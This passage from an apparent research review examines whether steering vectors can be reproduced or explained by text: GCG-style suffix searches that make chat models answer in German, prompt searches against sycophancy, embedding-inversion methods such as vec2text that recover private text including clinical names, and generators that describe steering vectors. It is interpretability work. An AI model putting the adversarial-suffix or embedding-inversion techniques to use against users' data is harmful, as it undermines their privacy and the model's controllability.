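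The sycophancy results show other signs of guessing. Saini, Tang and Liu measured how far the activations extended along the sycophancy direction. Direct steering and RESGA moved the average towards zero but left the values widely spread, while SAEGA brought them all close to zero. The logit lens also showed almost no preference between A and B at any layer. The researchers treat this as precise neutrality on every question, but it looks more like the model has stopped considering the questions. If some of the users' opinions are right and others wrong, a model that judged them on their merits would firmly agree with some and firmly disagree with others.

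It is also unclear why zero should be neutral. Mayne and colleagues found that activations contain some components regardless of the text, so ordinary text can lie far from zero along a given direction. The midpoint between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples would be a more natural neutral point, unless the researchers first subtracted an average activation.

### Active features under steering and prompting

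Saini, Tang and Liu also used a sparse autoencoder to count the active features per token. Without intervention, about 50 were active. Direct steering raised the count to over 150, while SAEGA prompts kept it between 50 and 60. RESGA prompts fell between the two. The researchers conclude that direct steering pushes the model away from its natural activations and that SAEGA doesn't.

This may well be right, and it fits the finding in *Manifold Steering* that straight-line steering leaves the surface on which natural activations lie. But the size of the jump is hard to interpret, because researchers train autoencoders on natural activations. The problem that Mayne and colleagues found with constants should mostly disappear here, since a steered activation still contains the original one, but the problem with negative values remains. If steering subtracts 3 from an inactive feature, the autoencoder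 cannot represent the resulting −3. In the case that Mayne and colleagues examined, however, the feature had a near-opposite (cosine −0.82), so a shift of −3 along the feature is also a shift of about +2.5 along its near-opposite. The autoencoder may then show the near-opposite as active, although nothing in the text concerns it. Some of the 100 extra features could have arisen this way.

For inversion, the gap between the counts matters more than its cause. If direct steering leaves over 150 features active and a SAEGA prompt leaves 50 to 60, the prompt has not put the model in the steered state. Direct steering also changes the activations at the layer where the researchers add the vector, whereas the prompts change them from the early layers onwards. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, SAEGA's shift was often at right angles to the steering vector's. Flattening thousands of dimensions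 into two can distort angles, but if the states matched, the two shifts would point the same way in the plot.

The prompts mostly don't match the vectors' behaviour well either. Qwen agreed with users 79% of the time under direct steering, but only about 50% of the time with the prompts. The lower rate is better for reducing sycophancy, but an inverse should reproduce the vector's effects, including its failures. On the sycophancy test, steering and prompting gave reasonably close results only for Llama, at 54.5% and about 50%. On hallucination, the results were also within six points for both Llama and Qwen, but they probably come from different sets of questions.

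For a given v, the score f depends only on the angle between the prompt's activation and v, so it doesn't measure how closely the prompt reproduces the steered activation. As with the cosine in the earlier toy model, a prompt can score well even when its activation is further from the steered activation than the unsteered one was. Akar tries to reproduce the full steered state, which is a much stricter requirement than pointing in the right direction.

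### Reading the prompts

Searches that start from random tokens mostly produce fragments. For hallucination, RESGA found "Ikea Good Donation show indicators -> namely suicides" for Llama, while SAEGA found "bob Ancat example, Cat theyena". The prompts for Gemma mix several scripts and sometimes include reserved, unused tokens from its vocabulary. Saini, Tang and Liu treat the fluency penalty as a measure of how familiar the text is to the model, not of whether a person could read it, and they list the incoherence of their most effective prompts as a limitation.

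One random start did produce proper English. RESGA's example for sycophancy in Llama is "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,", which reads like part of a sentence from a history book and has no visible connection with flattery or honesty. SAEGA's example for the same trait and model contains the German word for "stories" and a reference to code. The table suggests that both prompts make Llama equally neutral, but it is hard to see what meaning they share.

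Starting the search from a readable sentence gives better prose that is close to readable, but its meaning drifts during the search. One prompt for reducing sycophancy became "Let's examine the process step by step". The fluency penalty probably helps preserve the sentence. Akar, whose search has no such penalty, found that a readable start made essentially no difference to how often the search succeeded, and concluded that the method does not keep the tokens coherent with one another.

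The step-by-step sentence might reveal something about sycophancy, perhaps that a model flatters less when it works through a question than when it answers at once. It might also be a generic phrase that improves many kinds of answers. One could test this by searching with a different persona vector from the same starting sentence. If the search again produced an instruction to go step by step, the phrase would not be specific to sycophancy.

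Searching away from a trait also makes the text less likely to name it. A direction built from sycophantic examples minus others has a fairly definite positive end, but text at the negative end could be blunt, analytical, indifferent or on an unrelated topic. Saini, Tang and Liu had good reason to search towards the negative end, since they wanted to suppress the trait. But someone who saw "Let's examine the process step by step" without the label would more likely think the prompt was about arithmetic than flattery. To find out what a vector means, it would be better to search towards it, where a prompt such as "agree with everything I say" should score well.

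## Reproducing an "answer in German" vector with a short text

Akar's thesis (ETH Zürich, August 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether a text can replace a steering vector. Akar took a vector that makes small chat models answer English questions in German, then searched for 20-token suffixes that would put the model in the same state when placed after the question. The suffixes produced German answers about as often as the vector did. However, most of the suffixes are unreadable, and there is much less evidence that a readable version works.

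### Building the target

The vector comes from Dolly, a public dataset of instructions with answers. Each contrast pair has a question and its answer in German on one side and in English on the other. Akar recorded the activations at the second-to-last token of each text and averaged the differences separately at each of four layers. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, these were layers 10, 14, 18 and 22.

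The questions in these pairs also change language, so the vector could partly represent "the user writes in German". Akar checked this with a second vector, made from pairs in which the questions stayed in English and only the answers changed language. At a strength of 1.0, suffixes for the two vectors did about equally well. On Gemma-2-2B, 53.3% of answers were in German for both vectors, and on Qwen3-1.7B, 80.0% and 83.3% were. Both vectors still come from German answers rather than requests for German, so the text that matches them best isn't necessarily an instruction.

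Akar matches activations only at the fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and the answer, which the thesis calls filler tokens. To build the target for a question x, Akar runs the model on x alone, adds αv at every filler position in the four layers, and records the resulting activations t. A candidate suffix s then has the loss

L(s) = Σ ‖a(x, s) − t‖²

where a(x, s) is the activation with the suffix in place and no steering, and the sum covers every filler position in all four layers. Suppose there were one layer and two filler positions, with targets (3, 3) and (1, 2). A suffix that produced (3, 1) and (2, 2) would have a loss of 4 + 1 = 5.

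Unlike most steering, this method adds nothing while the model writes its answer. It still works, presumably because a model that has begun in German tends to continue in German. When Akar added the vector this way, without any suffix, Gemma-2-2B answered 27 of 30 test questions (90%) in German. A suffix that reproduced the vector faithfully should therefore also score about 90% on this model, rather than 100%.

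### The search and its success rate

Akar calls the method ActGCG. Like GCG, it searches for a suffix by swapping tokens, but it minimises the distance to the target activations instead of making a particular output more likely. The suffix starts as a row of x's. At each of 250 steps, the search tests 512 candidates, each with one token changed, and keeps the best. This amounts to about 128,000 candidates per question.

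With a separate suffix for each question and a strength of 2.0, Gemma-2-2B answered 86.7% of the test questions in German, one question fewer than with the vector. The rate was 96.7% for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and 100% for Llama-3.2-3B. Akar measured direct steering only on Gemma-2-2B, so we can't tell whether the suffixes for the other models match or outperform their vectors. Suffixes of up to 50 tokens did little better.

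An answer counted as German if a language-detection program classified it as German and the answer did not get stuck repeating itself. The program sometimes misclassifies short German answers that contain English names, so the true rates may be slightly higher. The test also doesn't check the content of the answers, so a suffix that made the model answer a different question in German would still pass. These figures therefore show only a coarse match in behaviour.

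The margins of error are also wide. A score of 26 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 95%. The search also involves chance. Gemma-2-2B's success rate at strength 1.0 went from 53.3% to 70.0% when the model was run at higher numerical precision, but Akar considers this gap within the normal variation between random seeds.

The alternatives did worse by more than that on Gemma-2-2B. Suffixes found with a cosine loss reached 53.3% at best. Akar also ran the original GCG to find suffixes that make the model begin with "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). This gave German answers on 36.7% of questions for Gemma-2-2B and 83.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. Akar tried only this opening, and a more natural one might have done better.

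A prefix, unlike a suffix, can affect the activations of the question, so Akar also searched for prefixes on Gemma-2-2B. At strength 2.0, prefixes succeeded on 60.0% of questions when the target had the vector added only at the filler tokens, but on 33.3% when it was also added at every question token. At strength 1.0, the broader target did slightly better, but both rates were below 25%. The high success rates for suffixes may therefore depend on having only a few positions to match, and they are weak evidence that a short text could imitate a vector added throughout the prompt.

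### Soft suffixes

To find out how much the vocabulary limits the search, Akar replaced the 20 tokens with 20 learned vectors and trained them on the same loss. These soft suffixes came closer to the target activations than any suffix made of real tokens. The table shows the percentage of answers in German.

| Model | Strength | Soft suffix | Real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0 | 96.7 | 53.3 |
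| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 93.3 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 70.0 | 96.7 |

At strength 1.0, being limited to real tokens clearly hurts. The target produces German almost every time, but real tokens don't get close enough to it.

At strength 2.0 on Qwen3-1.7B, the order reverses. The soft suffix often led to empty answers, and Akar suspects that the vector was too strong and pushed the activations to values the model could not handle. Braun describes this known risk of steering: a large enough shift gives later layers activations unlike any that occurred in training. The suffixes made of real tokens had the same target but did very well, possibly because they fell short of that target.

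Undershooting could also explain why 2.0 was the best strength for real tokens when Akar tried values from 0.4 to 5.0. If a suffix can cover only half the distance to its target, aiming for a strength of 2 leaves the model about where a perfect match for a strength of 1 would. The thesis doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the most successful suffixes match a weaker version of the vector better than they match their own targets.

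Replacing each learned vector with its nearest token destroyed the effect completely: the resulting text produced no German answers at all.

### One suffix for many questions

A suffix tailored to one question could work only because of something specific to that question. Akar therefore also searched for universal suffixes, using the loss summed over 20 training questions, and tested them on 30 new ones. The universal suffix for Llama-3.2-3B worked on 95.0% of the training questions and 96.7% of the new ones. The suffixes for the other two models worked less often on new questions, dropping from 90.0% to 73.3% for Gemma-2-2B and from 95.0% to 80.0% for Qwen3-1.7B.

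Some of these suffixes also worked on other models. The one for Qwen3-1.7B scored 95.0% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 60.0% on the larger Qwen3-4B, while the one for Llama-3.2-3B scored 95.0% on the 1-billion-parameter version. Gemma-2-2B's suffix scored 65.0% on an older Gemma model of the same size but only 5.0% on Gemma-2-9B. These tests used the training questions, so the scores are a little high.

The failure on Gemma-2-9B suggests that this suffix relied on quirks of the smaller model. A larger model from the same family should follow a request for German at least as well, so we would expect a suffix containing a clear request to work there too.

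### Rewriting the suffix halfway through

Akar tried to make the universal suffixes readable by having a second, larger model rewrite them. The search runs as usual for 125 steps. The larger model then rewrites the suffix as coherent text of the same length, and the search continues from the new text for another 125 steps. In a variant, the larger model rewrites the suffix only after the last step. The table gives the percentage of answers in German.

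| Model | Rewriter | Training questions | New questions | Rewrite only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 90.0 | 73.3 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | GPT-5.5 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | 85.0 | 83.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 95.0 | 96.7 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 |

On Gemma-2-2B, rewriting the suffix halfway through raised success on new questions by 23 points with GPT-5.5 and by 10 points with Llama-3.1-8B. The gain was larger on Gemma-2-9B, where the suffix found without a rewrite worked on 5.0% of the training questions, while both rewritten suffixes worked on 100% of the new questions.

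However, these suffixes were probably no longer readable when the search ended. The second half of the search has no fluency penalty, and 125 single-token changes are enough to replace all 20 tokens six times. Akar does not print the finished texts, but concluded from runs that started from "Please answer in German" instead of a row of x's that the search does not seem to preserve readable text in general. In those runs, success stayed the same on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B and fell by one or two questions on the Qwen models.

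We can therefore expect only the texts rewritten at the end to be readable. The texts GPT-5.5 rewrote worked 70.0% of the time on Gemma-2-2B and 93.3% on Llama-3.2-3B, which is reasonable evidence that a fluent text can reproduce much of the vector's effect. When Llama-3.1-8B did the rewriting, the effect disappeared.

The rewriter may also have guessed the request. Akar says it received the current suffix and instructions to make it coherent, with no mention of German. But the thesis does not give the instructions' exact wording, and a half-finished suffix might well contain "Deutsch" or a few German words. A capable model could write "please reply in German" from little more than that.

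Such a guess would still be useful. Suppose the search turns an unlabelled vector into a jumble containing "Deutsch", and a second model rewrites the jumble as a request for German. Someone who didn't know what the vector did would now know. But the request would work because chat models follow instructions, whether or not it brought the activations any closer to the target.

Two results suggest that the model writing the rewrite guessed the request for German. First, the rate of German answers on Gemma-2-9B jumped to 100%, which a plain request would probably achieve on a larger model. Second, the rewrite raised the loss sharply, and by the end of the search the loss was about the same as without a rewrite, so the suffixes had become much better at producing German without matching the activations any better. Akar's explanation is instead that starting again from a new text helps the search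 explore. Llama-3.1-8B's final rewrite scored 0%, which suggests that this model, at least, did not guess the request from the finished suffix, since even a clumsy request for German should work occasionally.

A useful baseline would be the score for "Please answer in German" on the same 30 questions, without any search. Akar used the sentence as a starting point but reports no score for it. It might not have scored 100%, because small models are prone to answering in a language other than the one requested, which Philippy, Guo and colleagues call "language confusion" in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026). In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, Gemma 2 2B wrote only 42.1% of its summaries in German, although all of them should have been. Summarising is a different task, so this figure does not predict the plain request's score on Akar's questions. GPT-5.5's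 70.0% would be impressive against a baseline of 40%, but a baseline of 95% would mean that the search added nothing of practical use.

### From the suffix back to a vector

Akar also did the reverse on Gemma-2-2B, turning the suffix into a steering vector. For each of the 30 questions, Akar subtracted the filler-token activations without the suffix from those with it. With the suffix removed, adding the average of the 30 differences produced German answers on 66.7% of questions at strength 1.0 and 80.0% at strength 2.0. Adding each question's own difference instead produced German answers on 50.0% and 63.3%.

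The 50.0% is surprisingly low, because adding a question's own difference at strength 1.0 should bring the filler tokens roughly back to the state that the suffix had put them in, and the suffix itself worked 86.7% of the time. One possible reason is double counting. Heyman and Vandeputte distinguish a prompt's accumulated effect at a layer, which includes effects carried over from earlier layers, from the part that arises at that layer. Akar's differences are accumulated effects, but the experiment adds them at four layers in turn. If a suffix shifts an activation by 3 at layer 10 and by 5 at layer 14, with 3 of the 5 carried over, then adding both differences shifts the activation at layer 14 by 8 instead of 5. But if overshooting were the main problem, doubling the strength should have lowered the success rate, and it raised it to 63.3%.

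A more likely reason is that the suffix also affects the answer in other ways. Its tokens stay in the context while the model writes, so each word of the answer can attend to them directly, whereas the recovered vector changes only the filler tokens. If so, matching the filler tokens only partly explains why the suffixes work.

### Why an inexact match can be enough

The loss fell during Akar's search but did not reach zero, which is consistent with the proof by Mishra and colleagues that exact matches almost never exist. For the universal suffixes, the loss fell mostly in the first 100 steps and then levelled off.

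The two studies also gave text very different chances of reproducing the vector's effect. Mishra and colleagues steered at every position and, in their main search, looked for a replacement prompt as long as the original. Akar steered at a few positions just before the answer and allowed 20 extra tokens immediately before those positions.

It is less clear how close the suffixes came to the steered state. Akar reports the distance as a share of its value at step 0, when the suffix was a row of x's. The x's themselves change the activations and may move them away from the target. Suppose the question alone is 10 units from the target and the x's increase this to 20. A search that then halves the distance only gets the model as close as it would have been with no suffix. Akar does not compare the final distance with the length of αv, so the results establish a behaviour match but not an approximate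 state match.

A suffix can make the model answer in German even when the resulting activation is quite far from the target, partly because small changes to a language model's activations tend to have little effect on its output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved an activation gradually from one prompt's state to another's. The output hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly at a boundary. Prompts with different meanings mostly lay in different regions. If the same holds for German and English answers, a suffix only has to move the activation across the boundary, which it can do while remaining well short of the target.

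Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found similar plateaus in six models, including Qwen3-1.7B. They also tested whether models are more sensitive to some directions than to others. For pairs of concepts such as wealth and gender, they measured how far they had to push an early activation before the later layers responded strongly. Their results roughly fit the formula

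(x/s₁)ᵖ + (y/s₂)ᵖ = 1

Here x and y are the sizes of the push along the two concept directions, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes needed along each direction alone. If p is 2, the model is no more sensitive to the concept directions than to mixtures of them. The value of p was about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for concept directions.

The mismatch left over by a suffix should therefore do less harm if it is spread across many directions than if it lies along one meaningful concept, but the difference is small. If two directions are equally sensitive and p is 2.3, an even mixture reaches the threshold when its length along each direction is 0.74 of the threshold for that direction alone. Its total length is then √2 × 0.74, or about 1.05, so a mixed push can be only about 5% longer than a pure one before it reaches the threshold. The general plateau probably matters more, but Ferreira da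 Silva and Heimersheim measured it mainly at layer 2, on five-token texts, whereas Akar worked in the middle layers.

Some differences between two states may not affect the output. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) approximate the change that a steering vector v makes to a model's output scores as αJv, where α is the steering strength and the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each entry of the activation. If Ju = 0 for some vector u, then v and v + u have the same effect. For example, if the output depended only on the first of two numbers, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) would be interchangeable.

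To test this, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors at right angles to steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and sentiment. The traits in the models' answers changed by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. However, the random vectors all had a length of 1, so this is a weak test if the steering vectors were much longer. They also compared vectors made by two different methods and found that they had similar effects even when they pointed in quite different directions. But two vectors that barely affected a trait would also have similar effects, so this is not strong evidence either.

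If they are right, a suffix could miss the target by a lot in directions that don't affect the output and still work perfectly. Likewise, Akar's recovered vector could be quite different from the original and still produce German 80.0% of the time. The thesis does not report the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

German may also be an unusually easy case, because models seem to keep the language of a text fairly separate from its content. Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that sentences with the same meaning in different languages had activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 0.38 in the last layer. Adding the difference between two languages' vectors at the middle layer switched the language of the output while largely preserving its meaning. A vector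 for a trait like sycophancy has to change what the answer says, so a text may have to reproduce it more precisely. Akar tested one other concept, refusal. The suffixes reproduced it less well, and a suffix could match the target activations closely without producing the behaviour.

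## Models trained to generate the text behind a vector

Search methods such as ActGCG start from scratch for every vector and tend to produce gibberish. Another approach is to train a language model to take a vector as input and write the text behind it. Training pairs are easy to make, because anyone can run a model on ordinary text and record the vectors it produces. The generator also learns to write like its training data, so it needs no fluency penalty. Such generators recover text well from vectors that a model produces when it processes ordinary text. The newest one can also show what many steering vectors mean, but no one has yet tried its texts as prompts.

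### Guessing, re-embedding and correcting

The approach first worked well on text embeddings. A text embedding is a single vector that summarises a passage, and search engines compare these vectors to find passages with similar meanings. Earlier attempts to recover a passage from its embedding recovered little more than some of its words, without their order. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) presents vec2text, a method that often recovers short passages exactly.

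The method uses two models. The first guesses the passage from its embedding e, having trained on five million Wikipedia passages of up to 32 tokens. Its guesses are usually on topic but almost never exactly right. The second model, the corrector, improves the guess in a loop:

1. Embed the current guess, which gives ê.
2. Give the corrector e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess.
3. Let the corrector write a new guess, and return to step 1.

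Suppose the passage is about a mayor opening a hospital and the guess is about a mayor opening a school. The difference e − ê then points roughly from schools towards hospitals, which is the change the corrector needs to make.

Language models take a sequence of vectors as input, so a small network expands each of e, ê and e − ê into 16 vectors that sit alongside the word embeddings. These act as soft prompts, computed from the target instead of learned separately for each task. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses much the same design for activations, with an adapter that turns one activation into several soft tokens for a decoder to read.

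The table gives the percentage of passages that vec2text recovered exactly. The last column shows the results when vec2text keeps several guesses at each step and continues from those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

| Embedding model | Average length in tokens | First guess | 50 corrections | 50 corrections, several guesses kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 92.0 |
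| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 60.9 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 81 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The 92% exact recovery rate is a best case, for short passages from the same source as the training data. On clinical notes, vec2text recovered only 26% exactly, though it recovered 89% of full names. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) applies vec2text to commercial embedding models and warns against treating its results as a replication of the 92%, since the data and settings differ.

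In inversion generally, a high cosine similarity to the target doesn't show that the text has been recovered exactly. For GTR-base, the embeddings of the first guesses had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the target, although none of the guesses was exactly right.

### One method for every embedding model

Vec2text needs new models and millions of new training pairs for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, which avoids retraining for each embedding model. An ordinary language model writes candidate texts one token at a time, and at every step ZSinvert keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the target. The first round uses the prompt "tell me a story", and later rounds use a prompt for a sentence similar to the best one so far.

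A separate correction model then predicts the original passage from the candidates. Its input doesn't include the embedding, so it works for embedding models it was not trained on. Training it on candidates for 400 passages took ten minutes, and inverting one embedding takes about 90 seconds.

ZSinvert is less precise than vec2text. Its texts scored between 50 and 60 for word overlap with the original passages on four embedding models, where 100 means all the words match. The correction step raised this score for every model but lowered the cosine similarity to the target embedding. For GTR, word overlap rose from 32 to 54 while the cosine similarity fell from 0.94 to 0.87. The text closest to the original passage is therefore not always the one with the closest embedding.

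The text was not always fluent even when a language model proposed the words. For an email about a Florida county and a profitable picture, the search without correction produced "Congratulations St Lucie printing. yes my picture making the money so exciting now!!!" The language model shortlists 30 likely tokens at each step, but the search chooses among them by embedding score alone, so after enough steps the text is no longer what the language model would have written by itself. A generator trained on the vectors has an advantage because it can take the vector into account while still writing normally.

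### Sampling the texts near an activation

An activation at one position of a language model may reflect only part of the text before it, so many different texts can have similar activations there. *InversionView* (2024) trains a decoder to generate such texts and draws many samples for the same activation. A person then has to read the samples to find what they share. If all the samples mention Paris but have little else in common, the activation probably encodes Paris. The largest model in the case studies is GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters.

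Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, give this idea a more precise form. For a target activation ẑ, they define a probability distribution over texts x:

P(x; ẑ) ∝ p(x) · k(d(z(x), ẑ))

Here p(x) is how common the text x is in the data, z(x) is its activation, d is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), and k is a weight that shrinks as the distance grows. Suppose texts A, B and C are equally common, and their distances from the target give them weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. The generator should then write A two thirds of the time, B one third, and C never.

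The factor p(x) keeps the text fluent, because a string that nobody would write has almost no probability however close its activation is. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) + log k, the sum of a fluency score and a closeness score, much like the objective of EPO. EPO searches for the text with the highest score, whereas a generator samples from the distribution and so produces typical text.

Nobody can compute P for every possible text, so Luo and colleagues train a generator to approximate it. They fine-tune GPT-2 Small on the kind of text they are studying and add control layers that feed in the target activation. The part of each control layer that passes on content starts at zero, so at first the layers don't change what the generator writes. Training then gradually gives the activation more influence.

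Earlier designs supplied the activation as an extra token in front of the text. Luo and colleagues compared this design with control layers on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, counting samples whose activations fell outside the target's neighbourhood. Control layers reduced the average share of these misses from 10.2% to 3.5%, and the worst case from 60.5% to 31.7%. Even a 31.7% miss rate is manageable, since misses can be found by running the model on each sample and then discarded.

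The training data need deliberate noise. Different texts almost always have different activations, which is why SipIt can recover a prompt exactly, so a generator trained on clean pairs learns to return the one text that produced each activation. Luo and colleagues therefore add a random vector r to each activation, with probability

p(r) ∝ k(d(ẑ + r, ẑ))

With this noise added, an activation could have come from any of several similar texts, so the generator learns to spread its samples over them. Cosine distance ignores length, so a separate limit keeps the noisy activation's length within 10% of the original.

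### The feature consistency rate

Luo and colleagues compute a feature consistency rate instead of reading samples. They define a feature as any property f of a text that a rule or a language model can determine, unlike the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. The rate is the probability that a text sampled near the activation of a text x̂ has the same value of f as x̂, averaged over many choices of x̂.

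For example, take the sentence "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", which a good model continues with "Anna". One feature is the recipient (Anna), and another is the giver (Tom). Suppose the generator returns four sentences for an attention head's activation:

| Sampled sentence | Recipient | Giver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | Tom |
| 2 | Anna | Sam |
| 3 | Anna | Lee |
| 4 | Ruth | Sam |

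For this sentence, the recipient matches in three of the four samples (75%) and the giver in one (25%). If the names came from a long list, 75% would be far above chance, and we could conclude that the head mainly encodes the recipient.

Luo and colleagues used the rate to study Gemma-2-2B on prompts that show a few translations and then give a new word to translate. From about layer 13, the attention outputs consistently encoded the task, such as translating English into French, but they did not clearly encode the new word until layer 16. Samples from the layers in between should therefore share a task but differ in the word. Sampling is a more promising way to read vectors like function vectors than the logit lens, which returned fragments for Nadaf's vectors.

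The rate could also show what a steering vector changes. One would sample texts for an activation before and after adding the vector, and compute the rates for language, topic and tone relative to the original prompt. If only the rate for language fell, the vector would mainly affect language. However, someone has to choose which features to test, so an unexpected effect could go unnoticed.

### What changes when the target is steered

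Many of these generators have a narrow range. Luo and colleagues trained the one for sentences about giving on 100,000 examples, which filled fixed templates with different names, places and objects. Such a generator would probably turn a sycophancy vector into another sentence about two people and a gift. The 2025 version of *InverseScope* also worked reliably only on texts of a few dozen tokens. The version accepted at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, extends to models with up to 14 billion parameters and to texts unlike the training data. However, those texts still produce natural activations, unlike steering.

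Someone who wants to invert a steering vector with such a generator could give it either the steered activation or the bare vector. The steered activation still contains everything about the original prompt, so the generator may just write that prompt again. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, show how far an activation can move before its text is lost. They added random noise to the activations of 64 texts and searched for the tokens that best matched the result. In the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350m, recovery was nearly perfect even when the correlation between the noisy and original activations had fallen to 0.3. If the noise is at right angles to the original, as random noise in many dimensions nearly is, it must be about 3.2 times as long:

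1 / √(1 + 3.2²) ≈ 0.3

A very large region of activation space can decode to the same text. This would explain why Mishra and colleagues recovered the original question when they accepted the nearest token at each position of a steered prompt. The same tolerance may not hold for steering vectors, however, because they are not random noise. Onoo and colleagues also found much weaker recovery in GPT-2. Mishra and colleagues' result shows that steering need not erase the original text, but not how often a steered activation would decode to different text.

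Trained inverters seem less tolerant of unusual inputs than search methods. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut vec2text's reconstruction score to 13% of its original value, although the embeddings remained almost as useful for retrieval. ZSinvert, which runs a new search for each target, still worked with the same amount of noise, according to Zhang and colleagues. The noise in InverseScope's training should make its generator more robust, but steering can move an activation much further. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) steer one model with vectors as long as its typical activation. Adding such a vector at right angles to a typical activation makes the activation 41% longer, while InverseScope's noise changes the length by at most 10%.

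Models that answer questions about activations have a similar weakness. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* finds that many of their apparent successes come from paraphrasing the text near the activation, because predicting that text made up most of the training. Such a model could describe a steered prompt fluently without mentioning the steering.

Giving the generator the bare vector avoids this problem, since the generator then has no original prompt to repeat. But a bare vector is a difference between activations, and a generator trained only on complete activations has had no such differences as training inputs. The vector would lack, for instance, the components that all activations share.

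### Training on directions

An early forum post proposed training a model to predict prompts from their effects, as a way to interpret soft prompts and steering. The model would first learn to predict the text that comes before a given passage. Reinforcement learning would then reward it for prompts whose activations matched the target. The author doubted that optimising for activations would produce coherent language, but expected the results to keep some recognisable "vibe".

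De Schamphelaere and colleagues have now trained something close to this, though it reads a vector instead of a passage. Their generator starts as a copy of the model they study, Qwen3.6-27B. They add the vector v to the activation r of a placeholder token near the bottom of the generator, scaled to the same length as r:

r′ = r + ‖r‖ · v / ‖v‖

Training has two stages. In the first, the generator is trained on eight million vectors, each paired with a text. Half are natural activations from layer 42, paired with the text that produced them. The other half are encoder and decoder directions from a sparse autoencoder, paired with passages that strongly activate the corresponding feature. These directions resemble steering vectors much more than complete activations do, so training on them should reduce the off-distribution problem.

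In the second stage, the generator writes texts x for a vector and receives a reward based on the unmodified model's activations h_t(x) at each token t:

reward = the largest value of cos(v, h_t(x)) over the last 16 tokens, minus a small penalty for length

The reward does not measure fluency, but the texts stayed readable, at least over the 300 steps of this stage. A second language model assigned them slightly higher probability than the real passages behind the target activations. When Claude Sonnet 5 compared each text with the real passage for coherence, the generated text lost a third of the comparisons, won about a sixth and tied the rest. The forum author's worry has therefore not come true so far, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues have not tested how much further they can optimize the reward before the text degrades.

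The texts also matched natural activations well. The average cosine with the target, after subtracting the mean activation from both, was 0.76 for a single text and 0.82 for the best of eight, compared with 0.57 for the best passage in a collection of 10 million tokens. For one original text about milk from different mothers, the generator wrote that "different mothers' guts contained different bacteria".

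On a subset of 64 activations, EPO reached 0.40, while the best of eight generated texts reached 0.81. EPO took 280 times as much computing time per target as generating 64 texts, not counting the time to train the generator. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EPO because it optimised the cosine without subtracting the mean and started from only one set of random tokens per target.

### Identifying steering vectors

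De Schamphelaere and colleagues then tested the generator on steering vectors, which it had never seen in training. They made 334 difference-of-means vectors for concepts in text, such as calls to action, and trained another 119 vectors to produce personas, such as narcissism. For each vector, GPT-5.6 Sol read eight generated texts and tried to pick the matching description from ten. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

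| Source of the eight texts | Concept vectors | Persona vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained generator | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| The model under steering | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| Closest passages in 10 million tokens | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| New texts known to express the concept | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Generator before training | 19.5 | 13.2 |

This is strong evidence that readable text can convey what a steering vector means. The wrong answers for the concept vectors came from the same genre as the right one, so the judge could not succeed just by telling prose from code. A natural language autoencoder, which learns to describe activations so that a second model can rebuild them, did about equally well. The generator did much worse on vectors for code (69.5%) and mathematics (42.1%).

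But the generated texts are examples, and few resemble instructions. For the calls-to-action vector, the generator wrote advertising copy such as "Dive into our website!" For a vector that steers a model towards favouring fewer safety precautions, it wrote that Nikola Tesla believed restrictions limit the good machines can do. A reader can infer the persona from eight such texts, but putting a paragraph about Tesla in a prompt might have little effect on how a chatbot answers. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not use the texts as prompts, so they have not shown that the texts produce the same behaviour as the vectors.

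The reward also fails to measure a state match with the steered model, because it compares a text's activations with the bare vector. In the toy example, a misleading text had a perfect cosine by this comparison. The reward counts only the highest-scoring token in the generated text, but a prompt has to affect the tokens after it, including the user's question and the answer. The generator scales every vector to the same length, so it receives the same input for steering strengths of 1 and 2.

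### Text that names a vector without matching it

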